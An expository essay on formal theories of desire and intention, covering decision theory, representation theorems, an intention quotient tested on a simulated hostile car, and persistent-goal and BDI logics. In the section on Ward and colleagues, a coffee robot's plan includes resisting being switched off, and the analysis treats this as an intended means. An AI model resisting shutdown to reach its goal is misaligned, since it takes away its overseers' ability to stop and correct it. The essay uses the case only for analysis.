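| | Painted green | Painted green or crushed |
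|---|---|---|
| Go to the painter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lie down in front of the steamroller | 0 | 1 |

An agent who goes to the painter desires to be painted green but does not desire the disjunction, because the steamroller would have made it certain. So an agent can desire a goal without desiring everything that follows from it.

This works only because a better way of getting the consequence was available. If the alternative were to stay at home, with no chance of paint or steamrollers, going to the painter would maximise the probability of both, and the agent would desire both.

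Choices between two options cause the most trouble. Under the definition, the agent desires every outcome that is more probable after the chosen action than after the rejected one, and desires that every less probable outcome not happen, however little the agent cares about any of them. If Nora goes to the kitchen instead of staying put, and a floorboard on the way creaks, she counts as desiring the creak. The counterfactual version of the definition avoids this, since she would still go to the kitchen if she believed the floorboard were silent.

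### Tea and a meeting

In the examples so far, the definition wrongly attributed desires to the agent. When goals compete, it also misses desires the agent has. Suppose Nora has a meeting soon, and the office is much closer to the meeting room than the kitchen is. Being on time is worth 10 to her, tea is worth 1, and the values add up if she gets both.

| | Probability of tea | Probability of being on time | Expected utility |
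|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.63 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.63 |
| Go to the office | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.27 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.27 |

She sensibly goes to the office. Because the kitchen offered a better chance of tea, the definition implies that she does not desire tea. Since these are her only two options, it also implies that she desires to go without tea.

Treating tea and punctuality as one combined goal does not help. If the two are independent once she has chosen a room, the probability of getting both is 0.315 in the kitchen and 0.243 in the office, so she does not maximise that probability either.

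The definition also doesn't always pick out the goal that matters most. Suppose tea is worth 11 to Nora, slightly more than the meeting. The kitchen then has an expected utility of 11.93 and the office 11.97, so she still goes to the office. The definition implies that she desires to be on time and does not desire tea, although tea matters more to her. She goes to the office because her choice of room affects her chance of being on time more than her chance of getting tea.

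### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their estimated probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o after a) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o.

In standard decision theory, rational agents choose an action with the highest expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who finds a mushroom and is 0.8 confident that it is a delicious paddy straw and 0.2 confident that it is a poisonous death cap. A good meal has a utility of 1, staying hungry −1 and dying −100. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has −1, so a rational person leaves it. Under the behavioural definition, this person would then not desire a good meal, since eating the mushroom was the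 only action with any chance of providing one.

The definition agrees with expected utility when one goal is all that matters. Suppose every state in G has the same utility u, and every other state has the same lower utility v. Then

EU(a) = u × P(G after a) + v × (1 − P(G after a)) = v + (u − v) × P(G after a).

Since u − v is positive, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one most likely to reach G. This isn't always true when there are three or more utility levels, as there are for the mushroom.

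Given the utilities, Doyle and colleagues' comparison correctly implies that Nora desires tea. Whether she is on time or late, a world with tea is better by 1 than an otherwise identical world without it. They compare otherwise identical worlds because a simpler definition, on which desiring p means that every world with p is at least as good as every world without it, fails. If Nora desired both tea and punctuality in that sense, tea without punctuality would have to be at least as good as punctuality without tea, and the reverse. She would have to be indifferent between them, so her desires could never help her choose when she couldn't have both.

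Comparing worlds that are otherwise the same doesn't settle the trade-off between competing goals, so utilities have to. But someone has to supply those utilities, which brings back the grounding complaint against logics with primitive desires.

A single choice does not determine how much someone wants something. Nora goes to the office whether tea is worth 1 or 11 to her. But if a shortcut raised her chance of being on time from the kitchen, the point at which she switched to the kitchen would depend on how much tea is worth to her. The chance would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.864 if tea is worth 1, but only to more than 0.504 if tea is worth 11. Her choices across a range of situations therefore show how much she wants tea.

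### Recovering utilities and beliefs from preferences

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both utilities and degrees of belief from a person's preferences. He assumed that we act in the way we think "most likely to realize the objects of our desires", which is close to the behavioural definition. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains that he used preferences between conditional prospects, such as having tea if a coin lands heads and cake if it lands tails. In outline, the method works as follows:

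1. Find a proposition that the person does not care about in itself and thinks is as likely as not. Suppose Nora prefers tea to cake but is indifferent between "tea if heads, cake if tails" and "cake if heads, tea if tails". She must then think heads and tails equally likely.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C). The difference between A and B is therefore equal to the difference between C and D.
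3. Use the utilities to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between having B for certain and having "A if p, C if not", her credence in p is (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)).

For example, suppose Nora assigns a utility of 10 to being punctual, 1 to having tea and 0 to getting neither. If she is indifferent between having tea for certain and a gamble in which she is punctual if p is true and gets neither otherwise, her credence in p is 1/10. Ramsey's method measures beliefs as well as desires, whereas the behavioural definition takes beliefs as given.

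Leonard Savage extended this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) describes his system as sets of states, consequences and acts, with a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine a probability for each set of states and a utility for each consequence, and the person prefers acts with higher expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems.

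Savage's theorem requires preferences about a great many acts, including very strange ones such as "constant acts", which have the same consequence in every state. For example, Nora would need preferences about an act that gets her tea even when there is no tea in the building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially the same result with only two distinct constant acts.

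Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used in his argument against desire as belief, does not require such acts. In it, people have preferences between propositions, including propositions about what they will do. The desirability of a proposition is the utility a person expects if it is true, so it measures how welcome the news of its truth would be.

Desirability therefore depends on what the news would indicate. Suppose Nora thinks she is equally likely to go to either room, and that tea and punctuality are independent given her choice of room. Tea is worth 1 and punctuality 10, as before. Learning that she will have tea would raise her credence that she goes to the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower her credence that she will be on time from 0.7 to 0.62. The desirability of tea is then 1 + 10 × 0.62 = 7.2, while that of no tea is about 7.65. Although Nora likes tea, learning that she will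 have it would be slightly bad news, because it would suggest that she had gone to the kitchen, where she is less likely to be on time.

This calculation required Nora to have a credence about her own choice. According to the same notes, Isaac Levi objected that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them. Jeffrey's theory also does not generally determine a unique set of probabilities. The LessWrong discussion *subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions that extra conditions, such as unbounded utility, can make them unique.

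Real people's preferences may not satisfy the postulates. For example, people may have no view about some pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in allowing such gaps, as long as the person could fill them without violating other requirements such as transitivity. People with circular preferences do violate transitivity, and no assignment of utilities fits their preferences.

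Philosophers also disagree about what the utilities are. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* stresses that rational people merely act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not calculate it or even have the concept. On one interpretation, having certain utilities is just having preferences that fit them, which naturally extends the behavioural definition. But the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia suggest that the best explanation of why the representation fits is that it describes the beliefs and desires that cause the preferences. In that case, preferences are evidence of desires rather than what desires consist in.

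### The intention quotient

A simpler way to introduce degrees is to measure how close the agent comes to maximising the probability of the goal. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do this for policies in a Markov decision process. They compare the probability Pπ that the agent's policy reaches the goal from a given state with the highest and lowest probabilities, Pmax and Pmin, that any policy could achieve from there:

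intention quotient = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

The intention quotient is 1 for a policy that does as much as possible to reach the goal and 0 for one that does as much as possible to avoid it. It gets its name from its use as evidence of what an agent intends, but the calculation applies equally well to desire.

If we apply the formula to Nora's single choice between the kitchen, the office and staying put, the quotients for tea are 1 for the kitchen, 0.27/0.63 (about 0.43) for the office and 0 for staying put. So if she chooses the office in order to be on time, then on the graded version she also pursues tea to some degree. This again depends on which options we include, because without the option of staying put, the office has the lowest probability of tea and its quotient falls to 0.

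The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is 0 when the goal is certain or impossible, and the quotient is then 0/0, which is undefined. The scope therefore serves the same purpose as the non-triviality condition, but it comes in degrees.

To assess a whole course of events, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope of agency over its states. They also average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the scope is larger. Suppose an agent has a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 1 in one state, and a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0 in another. The overall quotient is 0.9, because the agent pursued the goal in the state where its choice mattered more.

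They find evidence of intention if the scope and the quotient both reach chosen thresholds, and evidence against it if there is enough scope but the quotient is sufficiently low. Otherwise, they look for more evidence in similar situations. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops this work, Cano Córdoba (2025) suggests setting the thresholds to match the standard of proof, which is higher in criminal trials than in most civil ones.

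The thesis gives three reasons why a policy aimed at a goal might not maximise that goal's probability. Training may have stopped too early, the agent may have trained on a slightly wrong model of its environment, or it may be balancing several goals, as Nora is. Cano Córdoba also proves that the quotient for avoiding a goal is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, while the scope of agency is the same for both.

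### A car and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues test the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. At each step the car can accelerate, brake or coast. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. The researchers exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since comparing the car with one that hardly moves would be unfair.

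They set the thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the scope of agency. In the original course of events, the car had a quotient of 0.73 for hitting the pedestrian, but its scope of agency was only 0.18. It had stayed close to the policy most likely to cause a collision, but no policy would have made much difference, so the evidence was insufficient.

They then varied how slippery the road was and where, how willing the pedestrian was to step in front of the car, and whether the truck was there. They added these variations five at a time and averaged the results over five runs.

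| Courses of events, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 courses of events, both numbers reached their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. This was correct, because the researchers had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance.

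They also compared this car with a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian and a cautious one.

| Car | Courses of events | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method produced a verdict on the hostile and cautious cars but not on the reckless one, even after the maximum of 100 courses of events. The test is easy because the researchers designed both the cars and the accident by hand. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would compare the method's verdicts with human judgments.

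### Effort and strength of desire

An agent can have a middling quotient for an outcome it does not desire. The reckless car took no account of the pedestrian, and this happened to put it about midway between the best and worst policies for causing a collision. An agent that weakly wanted a collision, or one that acted at random, could have a similar quotient, so the quotient should not be read as a degree of desire. Cano Córdoba treats a middling quotient for a harmful outcome as a possible sign of negligence or recklessness.

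The quotient also does not measure how much a goal matters to the agent compared with its other goals. Nora's trip to the office has the same quotient for tea whether tea is worth 1 or 11 to her. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left the case of agents with several conflicting intentions to future work.

Their probabilities also come from the model of the environment, not from the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 and accelerates accordingly. Its quotient is evidence of intentional speeding in slow areas, although the car may only be trying to drive as fast as the limit allows. Cano Córdoba defends this result for questions of accountability, because for other road users the fault is as systematic as deliberate speeding. To apply the behavioural definition of desire, one would have to recalculate all three probabilities from the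 car's own beliefs. If the car is certain that the limit is 80 and that it can stay below 80, it does not desire to speed.

Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, instead store the strength of each desire as a number inside the agent. In their basic rule, each update raises this number by 1 minus the degree to which the agent believes the goal is satisfied. The number therefore rises by 1 if the agent believes the goal is completely unsatisfied, and stays the same if it believes the goal is fully satisfied.

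In Rens and Moodley's example, an agent wants to watch a film and eat a snack. It can't eat in the cinema, and buying a snack first would make it miss the beginning, so it watches the film first. If buying the snack first offered a better chance of eating one, the behavioural definition would imply that the agent does not desire a snack when it goes to the film. In their architecture, the agent wants a snack throughout, and its desire grows the longer it goes without one.

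## How a desire so defined differs from an intention

An agent that wants to watch a film and eat a snack can decide to watch the film first and eat afterwards. During the film it does nothing to get the snack, but it has already decided to eat one, so it has an intention as well as a desire.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls an intention to do something later future-directed. Someone who intends to start a car right now has a present-directed intention. Bratman thinks a theory should begin with the future-directed kind, because people form intentions largely to coordinate what they do over time. Elizabeth Anscombe began with actions that people are already performing, as does the behavioural definition of desire.

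### Bratman's marks of intention

Suppose that at ten in the morning Nora decides to have tea at four, and two cafés offer her the same chance of getting it. She can settle on one that morning and stop thinking about it. Bratman notes that people sometimes do this when they find several options equally attractive. Under the behavioural definition, Nora counts as desiring tea whichever café she goes to. But the definition applies only when she sets off, so it can't represent her having already picked one.

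Her intention also persists, so she doesn't have to decide again at two and at three. The one-choice version of the definition doesn't require a desire to persist, since she can maximise her chance of tea at one moment and ignore tea the next. The policy version requires her to keep pursuing tea, but she could satisfy it by recalculating from scratch at every step, without settling on a plan.

Once Nora has decided to have tea at four, she has to work out how to get it, including whether she needs to buy milk. An agent that follows the best policy for getting tea will buy milk if it needs some, so the policy version covers the results of such reasoning without requiring the reasoning itself. The delivery robot with its fixed table could fetch milk at the right time without working anything out.

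Intentions also have to fit together. Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if a single plan containing them all could succeed if the person's beliefs are true. Ordinary desires don't have to be consistent, so someone can want to spend the same week in Paris and in Spain. Desires defined by behaviour don't have to be consistent either. When Nora goes to the corner café, which gives each customer either tea or cake, she counts as desiring tea and as desiring cake, even though she can't rationally intend to get both.

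A desire defined this way does resemble an intention in one respect, because it controls conduct. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu quotes Bratman's list of three central facts about intentions: they control conduct, they have inertia, and they feed into further practical reasoning. Ordinary desires often fail to control conduct because other desires outweigh them, but on the one-choice definition, a desire exists only if it controls the choice.

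Sinhababu holds that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, and that such pairs can explain the facts his critics cite. If he is right, a theory of desire and belief can account for intention without adding another state of mind. Bratman holds that intentions are a distinct state of mind, because plans guide later conduct in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not.

### Is it a definition of trying?

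A critic could therefore object that the behavioural definition describes intention or trying rather than desire. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, mention a woman who desires to start screaming at her boss but has decided not to. If she could have screamed but stayed quiet, the one-choice version implies that she had no desire to scream. If screaming and staying quiet were her only options, it also implies that she desired not to scream.

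This objection succeeds against the one-choice version, which leaves out every desire that is outweighed by another. That version defines something more accurately called the aim of the choice. But an agent doesn't always intend the aim of a choice, as Bratman shows with a video game example.

In Bratman's example, he plays two difficult games at once, one with each hand, and guides a missile towards a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows he can't hit both, because the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. Playing both games is still reasonable, since he will probably miss at least one target anyway. If he hits target 1 through skill and in the way he was trying to, he seems to have hit it intentionally. If that required intending to hit target 1, then he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying equally hard at both.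 He would then have had two intentions he knew were incompatible, even though his strategy was rational.

Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that. They must have intended something, but they can try to hit each target without intending to hit each one.

Maximising probability does not quite match trying either, as a numerical example shows. Suppose each missile would hit its target with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the machines shut down whenever both would hit.

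| | Hit target 1 | Hit target 2 | Hit one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play game 1 only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Play game 2 only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Play both | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Playing both games maximises the chance of hitting one target or the other, but not the chance of hitting target 1. Broersen defines an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success. By this definition, Bratman is attempting to hit one of the two targets but is not attempting to hit target 1. Most people would say that he is trying to hit target 1 with his left hand and target 2 with his right. But "hit one of them" is a sensible description of his overall aim, and he could consistently intend it.

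### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, make persistence part of the definition of intention. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the formulas. Nora has a persistent goal of having tea when she meets three conditions:

1. She believes that she does not have tea now.
2. In every course of events she has chosen from those she believes possible, she has tea later.
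3. She will not give up this choice before she believes either that she has tea or that she never will.

Under the first two conditions, tea is an achievement goal, and the third adds the commitment. An intention to act is then a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing the action by accident.

The third condition depends on what Nora does later. If she loses interest at noon for no reason, she did not have a persistent goal at ten, even if her state of mind at ten was identical to that of someone who would have kept going. Under the behavioural definition, however, if she bought milk at ten because that gave her the best chance of tea, she desired tea at ten, whatever happened at noon.

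Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that gives up a goal only on these two grounds as "fanatically committed". Suppose Nora wants tea only to stay awake in a meeting, and someone cancels the meeting. A fanatically committed Nora would still have to try to get tea. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a relativised commitment, in which the agent may also drop the goal under a further condition. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, point out that the definition does not specify this condition. It needs some limit, because if Nora could drop the goal whenever she no longer felt like pursuing it, she would not be committed to it at all.

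Munindar Singh raised a well-known objection to the theory, which Creel and colleagues explain. Under certain conditions, Cohen and Levesque can prove that a persistent goal will come true. Suppose Nora has the persistent goal of owning a tea plantation:

1. The theory assumes that nobody keeps a goal forever, so she will drop it eventually.
2. She can drop it only after coming to believe that she owns a plantation or that she never will.
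3. Suppose she never comes to believe that it is impossible. Then she must come to believe that she owns one.
4. Suppose also that she is never wrong when she believes this. Then at some point she owns a plantation.

Nothing in the argument requires Nora to act on her goal. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents do not procrastinate forever. Unless Nora comes to believe that the goal is impossible, she must at some point have a plan that she believes she is carrying out and that will achieve it. The policy version of the behavioural definition needs a similar condition to rule out an agent that always waits another minute.

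Singh also showed that agents in the theory can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. Someone who has just rung an alarm on purpose believes they have just rung it, so they can't have the persistent goal of having just rung it. Creel and colleagues instead tie each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack can then intend every stroke of the axe, because each one should leave a deeper cut than the last.

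Another difficulty is that an agent may have to know every step in advance. Someone who intends to make tea and finish a report may not yet know how the steps of the two plans will alternate. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will work.

Herzig and Lorini criticise the link between the action and the outcome. In a simplified version of the theory, an agent can intend that the sun come up merely because it plans to eat breakfast just before sunrise. Their own definition adds that the agent must believe that nobody else, including nature, will bring about the outcome. This excludes sunrise, and Broersen's requirement that some alternative have a lower chance of success excludes it in a similar way. They also drop the separate condition about persistence.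 In their logic, agents remember what they have chosen, so a goal lasts until the agent believes it has achieved it or something happens that its choice had excluded.

### Attempting and intending

Herzig and Lorini give the example of intending to go skiing in February. The intention prompts planning but does not yet produce an attempt to ski, whereas a lecturer's present-directed intention to switch to the next slide leads to an immediate attempt. Someone can therefore have an intention for months and attempt nothing. Buying a train ticket in December may be an attempt to make the trip possible, but a skier can have the intention without having bought one.

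*A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) presents a logic that relates intentions to attempts and also deals with reasoning about means and the persistence of intentions. *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action* (Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi, 2006) explains the logic's main idea, which is to take attempts as basic and define actions from them. A successful basic action, such as raising an arm, is an attempt made when the action's preconditions hold. If my arm is free, I raise it simply by attempting to. If it is paralysed, the attempt has no visible effect. If someone has tied it down with a rope, it may move a few centimetres.

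Their central axiom is that an agent attempts an action exactly when it has the goal of attempting it. The axiom also covers sequences of actions that the agent attempts without checking the results along the way. In their example, a football-playing robot has the goal of turning right, advancing and shooting. If another player blocks it, the robot still attempts all three in order, because it gets no information that would make it act differently.

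On this account, a present-directed intention is the goal of performing an action, not merely attempting it. An agent with such an intention always makes the attempt and does not believe that a precondition is missing, but an agent can meet both conditions without having the intention. In an example from Alfred Mele, Brett offers Belton fifty dollars to attempt to solve a chess problem within five minutes, and adds that Belton need not solve it. Belton has a reason to attempt the problem but may not intend to solve it.

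Lorini and colleagues relate an attempt to an action and use no probabilities, while Broersen relates it to a result and compares the chances of success. If Belton's only alternative is to ignore the chessboard, working on the problem gives him the best chance of solving it. He therefore attempts to solve it in Broersen's sense, and the one-choice definition implies that he desires to solve it. The counterfactual version can give a better answer, because Belton would take a quick look if he came to believe that this would earn the money and that only a tedious search through every possible move would solve the problem.

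### Would another action do just as well?

People also use "intention" for the purpose of an action, as when someone goes to the kitchen with the intention of getting tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that this phrase redescribes the action in terms of the agent's reason for it, rather than referring to a separate state of mind. The reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Malle and Knobe similarly think the phrase often names a desire. Someone may buy a lottery ticket "with the intention of" winning the jackpot, but they can't strictly intend to win, since winning is beyond their control.

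Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. In their first version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided the same outcome were guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

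The definition separates purposes from side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

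Their coffee robot shows how the definition treats the means to a goal. To fetch coffee, the robot has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. Suppose that coffee has a value of 1 to the robot and nothing else matters to it, that the full plan is certain to work, that the robot gets no coffee if it skips any step, and that the machine makes a noise. The table compares the full plan, which is worth 1, with an alternative for each outcome.

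| Outcome | Alternative | Value of the alternative | Value if the outcome were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has beans | Skip getting beans | 0 | 1 |
| The machine makes espresso | Skip operating the machine | 0 | 1 |
| The robot stays on | Do not resist being switched off | 0 | 1 |
| There is coffee | Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| There is a noise | Skip operating the machine | 0 | 0 |

The robot intends the first four outcomes, because guaranteeing any of them would make an alternative as good as the full plan. Guaranteeing the noise would not help, since the robot still wouldn't have coffee. The robot therefore intends the means to its goal but not the side effect.

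Maximising probability does not separate means from side effects as reliably. If the robot's only alternative is to stay where it is, the one-choice definition implies that it desires the noise, just as Nora counted as desiring the creak of the floorboard. The definition can also fail to count a means as desired. If the robot passes up a surer route to the beans because that route would leave no time to make coffee, it does not maximise its chance of getting beans. It therefore counts as not desiring them, even though it needs them.

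If the anaesthetist's only alternative is to refuse, the one-choice definition counts her as desiring the patient's death. Under Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome, she does not intend the death, because making it certain if she refused would give her no reason to refuse. The modeller doesn't have to add an overdose to the anaesthetist's options to get this result.

An agent often has several reasons for acting, none of which is enough by itself. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so that donating is worth 3 overall. Keeping her money would be worse than donating if she got one benefit anyway (worth 2), but better if she got two (worth 4). The second version of the definition looks for a smallest set of outcomes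 that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative at least as good. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also gets a newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because leaving it out makes no difference and it therefore belongs to no smallest set.

The final version also requires the agent's choice to affect the outcome in the actual circumstances. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a submarine misses the signal and enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this. Ward and colleagues prove that agents never intentionally cause outcomes they believe they can't influence. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner lacks this property. It implies that a program seeking more viewing time may intend its user to fall asleep with the app running, even if the program can't cause this.

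The test identifies why Nora chose the office over the kitchen. If going to the kitchen gave her the same chance of being on time, she would prefer the kitchen. If the kitchen gave her only the same chance of tea as the office, she would still choose the office. She therefore goes to the office in order to be on time. This is true whether tea is worth 1 or 11 to her, so the reason for her choice need not be what she wants most.

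The comparison uses the agent's utilities, so someone has to supply them. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always maximises expected utility, whatever the observer changes, and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. The last condition is necessary because, if someone hands the coffee robot beans and getting more doesn't lower its utility, it could keep getting them, and the observer would see no change.

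The law sometimes uses a broader notion of intention than Ward and colleagues do. They discuss a case from Hal Ashton in which someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber may not want anyone to die, but lawyers can say that he or she indirectly intends the deaths, because they are an almost certain side effect. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which requires the agent to desire the outcome, at least as a means.

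### How people tell desires from intentions

Malle and Knobe studied how ordinary people distinguish desires from intentions, rather than what the two really are. They proposed that people consider whether the attitude is towards the person's own action, whether it results from reasoning, and how committed the person is. They tested this by counting verbs in newspapers and magazines and by asking two groups of students (109 and 206) to fill in missing verbs. The choices included desire verbs such as "want" and "hope" and intention verbs such as "plan", "intend" and "decide".

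In the press sample, 98% of intentions, plans and decisions were about the person who held them, compared with 63% of wants, wishes and hopes. The students followed the same pattern. When a speaker insisted that someone else be back by midnight, 94% chose a desire verb. When the speaker was talking about their own return by midnight, 82% chose an intention verb.

One item on the role of reasoning described Beth, who was in financial trouble. When respondents completed a sentence about her, 91% chose a desire verb for making a lot of money fast, and 89% chose an intention verb for the next part, that she therefore ___ to buy high-risk stock. When another version described her as afraid of losing money, 71% chose a desire verb for the same action, because she was still deliberating about it.

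Three sentences about a woman moving to Europe show the effect of commitment.

| What the sentence adds | Students choosing an intention verb |
|---|---|
| She has already given notice | 84% |
| She would move next year | 41% |
| She would move some day, and it has been her childhood dream | 15% |

Giving notice is an actual choice that involves a sacrifice, and it led most students to choose an intention verb. This supports the objection that a definition based on actual choices describes something closer to intention. However, the students had to choose one verb, so choosing "plans" does not mean they thought the woman did not want to move. The sentences also differed in more than one way, since only the last mentioned a dream. The results concern how English-speaking students use certain verbs, and a technical definition of desire can reasonably depart from that usage.

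### Ways to keep the two apart

One way to separate desire from intention is to define desire by dispositions and leave actual choices to intention. On this definition, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to maximise her chance of getting it when nothing else is at stake. She can then desire tea while hurrying to a meeting, and the woman with the difficult boss can desire to scream. The drawback is that a single choice is no longer enough to establish what someone desires. This definition also doesn't completely separate desire from intention, because a future-directed intention seems to involve dispositions too, such as dispositions to look for means and to reject conflicting plans.

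Desires and intentions differ more in what it takes to give them up than in how long they last. A theory can treat desire as a state at one moment and intention as something that lasts, but a childhood dream can last for decades, and someone can form an intention and abandon it a minute later. Nora can stop wanting tea without any new information, but if she has decided to have tea at four, she normally needs some reason to reconsider. Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal are one attempt to specify such reasons, though a better definition would describe her present commitment without depending on what she does later.

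The formal construction uses a set of states G for the goal and a separate symbol a* for the chosen action, which suggests another distinction. Desire could relate an agent to G, and intention could relate it to the action or policy it has settled on. Nora would desire tea and intend to go to the kitchen. This fits Malle and Knobe's finding about newspapers, but people can also desire actions and intend outcomes. Someone may intend to get friends together on Friday, send the invitations and refuse other plans for the evening, knowing that it is up to the friends whether they come.

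## Inferring another agent's desires from its actions

The behavioural definition derives an agent's desires from its beliefs, its options and its choice, but an observer usually sees only the choice and has to guess the rest. For example, someone who gets an invitation for Friday evening can easily guess that the sender wants company, because they take for granted, among other things, that the sender expected the message to arrive and could have spent the evening alone.

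### Two explanations of one trip

Suppose an observer sees Nora go to the kitchen and knows that her only options were the kitchen and the office. The table shows her estimated chances under two beliefs about where the tea is. In both cases, she thinks going to the right room gets her tea nine times in ten.

| What Nora believes | Tea, if she goes to the kitchen | Tea, if she goes to the office | No tea, if she goes to the kitchen | No tea, if she goes to the office |
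|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is in the kitchen with probability 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| The tea is in the office with probability 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Going to the kitchen maximises her chance of tea if she has the belief in the top row, and her chance of avoiding tea if she has the belief in the bottom row. The kitchen is better by 0.36 in both cases, so the trip fits both explanations equally well.

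The option of staying put would break the tie, because someone who wanted to avoid tea could make sure of it by not going anywhere. But the observer would have to know that Nora thought she could stay put. If she had a letter to deliver to one of the two rooms, she may not have thought so.

Even an observer who knows all of Nora's beliefs and options can't infer a single goal from her action. Suppose the trip could end in any of ten ways. Each of the 1,024 sets of these outcomes is a possible goal, and together they form 512 pairs of a goal and its opposite. If Nora has only two actions available, whichever one she takes maximises the probability of at least one goal in each pair. Her trip therefore maximises the probability of at least half of the possible goals, most of which nobody would think of attributing to her.

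### Weighing goals by probability

Observers can deal with this by comparing a few plausible goals and asking how well each one predicts what they saw. Suppose that Nora wants either tea or a book, and that the observer thinks these equally likely. If she wants tea, she will go to the kitchen with probability 0.8. If she wants the book, which is probably in the office, she will go to the kitchen with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's new credence that she wants tea:

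P(tea | kitchen) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she goes to the kitchen again on another day, and the two trips are independent given her goal, the credence rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

The starting credences are called the prior, and they matter a lot when there is little evidence. If Nora rarely drinks tea and the observer starts with a credence of 0.1, one trip raises it to 0.31 and two raise it to 0.64. The prior also determines which goals the observer considers. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to want a biscuit from the kitchen, the credence in tea can never rise above one half, however often she goes there, because either desire would lead to the same trips.

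The independence assumption can fail too. If Nora went back to the kitchen only because she had left her keys there, the second trip gives no further evidence about whether she wants tea, and the credence should stay at 0.8.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 come from a noise model, which describes how reliably people choose the best action for their goal. An observer who applied the behavioural definition strictly would rule out the book after one trip to the kitchen and rule out tea after one trip to the office, and would have no explanation left for someone who did both. A common alternative makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

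P(a | G) = exp(β × P(G after a)) / Σ exp(β × P(G after a′)), summed over every available action a′.

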